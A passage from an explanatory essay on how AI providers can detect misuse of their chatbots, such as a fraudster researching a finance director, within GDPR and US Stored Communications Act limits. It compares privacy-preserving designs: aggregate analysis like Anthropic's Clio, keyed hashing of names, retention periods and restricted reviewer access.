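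Necessity is closely related to data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. If a provider could find the person impersonating the finance director from short coded records, it would struggle to justify keeping the full text of everyone's conversations for a year. A separate rule limits how long a provider may keep data in a form that identifies people. Neither rule sets a number of days, so the provider has to be able to explain why it chose 30 or 90.

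Data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions has extra legal protection. To process it, a provider needs a further ground beyond legitimate interest, such as explicit consent. This makes account monitoring difficult, because people mention their illnesses and politics while discussing other things. A monitor can also create protected data itself, for example by labeling a user as a likely dissident in order to protect him.

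The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An automatic ban that costs a freelance translator her income could qualify. These decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract, and even then the person can usually demand that a human reconsider. Adding a human reviewer doesn't always avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves every ban above a score of 90 adds little protection.

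In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that data under a pseudonym is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the person. This might help an AI provider that receives only a coded user ID from an API customer, but the conversation often identifies the user anyway. In November, the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR and loosening the conditions for automated decisions under a contract.

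### What American law lets a provider disclose

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what some online services may disclose voluntarily. Congress wrote it for email and remote computing, and it is uncertain how well the law applies to chatbots. Its protection for stored material may depend partly on whether the provider can use that material for purposes beyond storing and processing it for the customer, as many AI providers can.

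Where the law applies, a provider generally can't disclose the content of a user's communications to anyone unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to the government if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It would cover a credible threat to kill a former girlfriend but not a plan to defraud a company.

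The provider would need another way to report the person impersonating the finance director. It could rely on the user's consent, if its terms are clear enough, or argue that disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. Another exception lets a provider give police evidence of a crime that it obtained "inadvertently", but a company that built a monitor to look for crime may struggle to show this. Otherwise, the provider can describe the danger without revealing content and wait for the police to return with a warrant.

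Account details follow different rules. The Act restricts when a provider can voluntarily give a subscriber's records to the government, but generally allows it to give them to private parties. A provider may therefore find it easier to give the impersonator's email address to a voice-cloning company than to the police. The GDPR would limit both disclosures for a user in the EU.

The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, restrains the government but not a company checking its own service. If officials directed a provider to search users' conversations, however, a court might treat the provider as their agent and require a warrant. A provider that works closely with the police should therefore have its own reasons for each search and decide for itself whether to run it.

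### Looking at groups instead of individuals

A provider can learn a good deal about misuse without examining individual accounts. Anthropic described one system for doing this, Clio, in December 2024. A model records the topic of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar records, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts then browse the groups, which are arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

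Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. In real use, it helped expose a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like misuse. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it can trace a group of conversations back to accounts under tighter access controls, and much of the privacy protection then depends on those controls.

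Clio is of little use for finding the finance director's impersonator because its main safeguard is to discard groups with too few accounts, and a group about the director would contain only one. The same rule hides both a woman looking for her violent former partner and the partner looking for her.

Aggregate analysis could still improve a monitor that looks at individuals. A tool like Clio could estimate, across millions of conversations, how often innocent users ask for reporting lines, suppliers or transcripts of one person's talks, without anyone reading individual accounts. Those frequencies would give the provider one of the two probabilities in each likelihood ratio, and let it estimate how many innocent people a rule would flag before launching it.

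### Storing less about each account

The simplest way to shrink an account's record is to keep a risk score for each request and delete the text. A leak might then show that someone scored 7 out of 10 on a Tuesday, which would be unpleasant for them but reveal little about their life. Scores can identify a user who makes many mildly alarming requests. But the four requests about the finance director would each score low, and adding up the scores would not reveal the reconnaissance.

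Keeping a short coded note of each request would preserve more of the pattern. A model marks which of a fixed set of subjects the request concerns, such as a person's career, colleagues, recorded speech or payment duties. Software then hashes the person's name with a secret key, so the same name always gives the same code. The provider stores the subject, the code and the date, and deletes the rest. If one account asks about all four of these subjects under one code within a month, the monitor raises an alert.

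This would catch the invented user, and a thief who stole the notes without the key couldn't easily tell whom the user had researched. But anyone with the key can hash a name and search the notes for the resulting code, so a court could still order the provider to find everybody who had asked about a particular politician. The method also fails if the user writes "the CFO" in one request and her name in the next, unless the model identifies both as the same person before the software makes the code.

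If the provider deleted the key every 30 days, neither it nor a court could use the old codes. The invented requests span 11 days, so the key would change between the first and the last about 37% of the time, and the requests before the change could not be linked to those after it. Overlapping keys would prevent this, but each key would have to be kept longer.

Deleting the text also hurts innocent users. The reviewer in the invented case looked for an invoice, other job candidates or a product description before deciding how worried to be. With only coded notes, she couldn't do that. She might have to ask the user, or start keeping text after the alert and wait for his next request, which may never come. An innocent user who appeals would also have no conversation to point to.

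An expiry date is easier to understand and to audit. Thirty days would comfortably cover the invented case, but if the user had sent one request every two weeks, the store would never hold more than three of the four requests at once. Also, if a victim reports a fraud two months after the research began, the provider can no longer see how it started or replay the account's early requests to test a new monitor. A provider could compromise by deleting the full text after 30 days and the coded notes after 90, as long as it didn't keep extending both deadlines whenever an investigator found the data useful.

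With pseudonymous identifiers, analysts would see a code in place of a user's name and email address, and would need a second person's approval to link the code to the user. This prevents an employee from idly looking up a neighbour. The protection is limited because conversations also contain clues to who the user is. Lermen and colleagues' agent named two-thirds of its test users after the researchers had removed direct identifiers. Pseudonymous identifiers also make some links harder to find. Software can still match two identical payment card numbers after scrambling them, but it can't detect that two scrambled email addresses were nearly the same.

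A provider can also have automated systems do the routine reading and let people read conversations only after an alert. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains from Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled path, and a log they can't alter records each instance. The company gives an automated flag as one example of grounds for access, so there may be others. Eligible organisations can see the access logs, but consumers have to trust Anthropic to check them.

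If people can read only what the monitor flags, they will rarely discover what it misses. With wider access, an experienced investigator or a researcher checking a random sample might notice something strange in an account with a low score. The provider can make up for part of this loss by letting staff read an account after a specific outside tip, and by testing the monitor with planted accounts whose owners have agreed to be read. The provider would still miss some attackers whom a curious employee with free access to everyone's conversations might have found.
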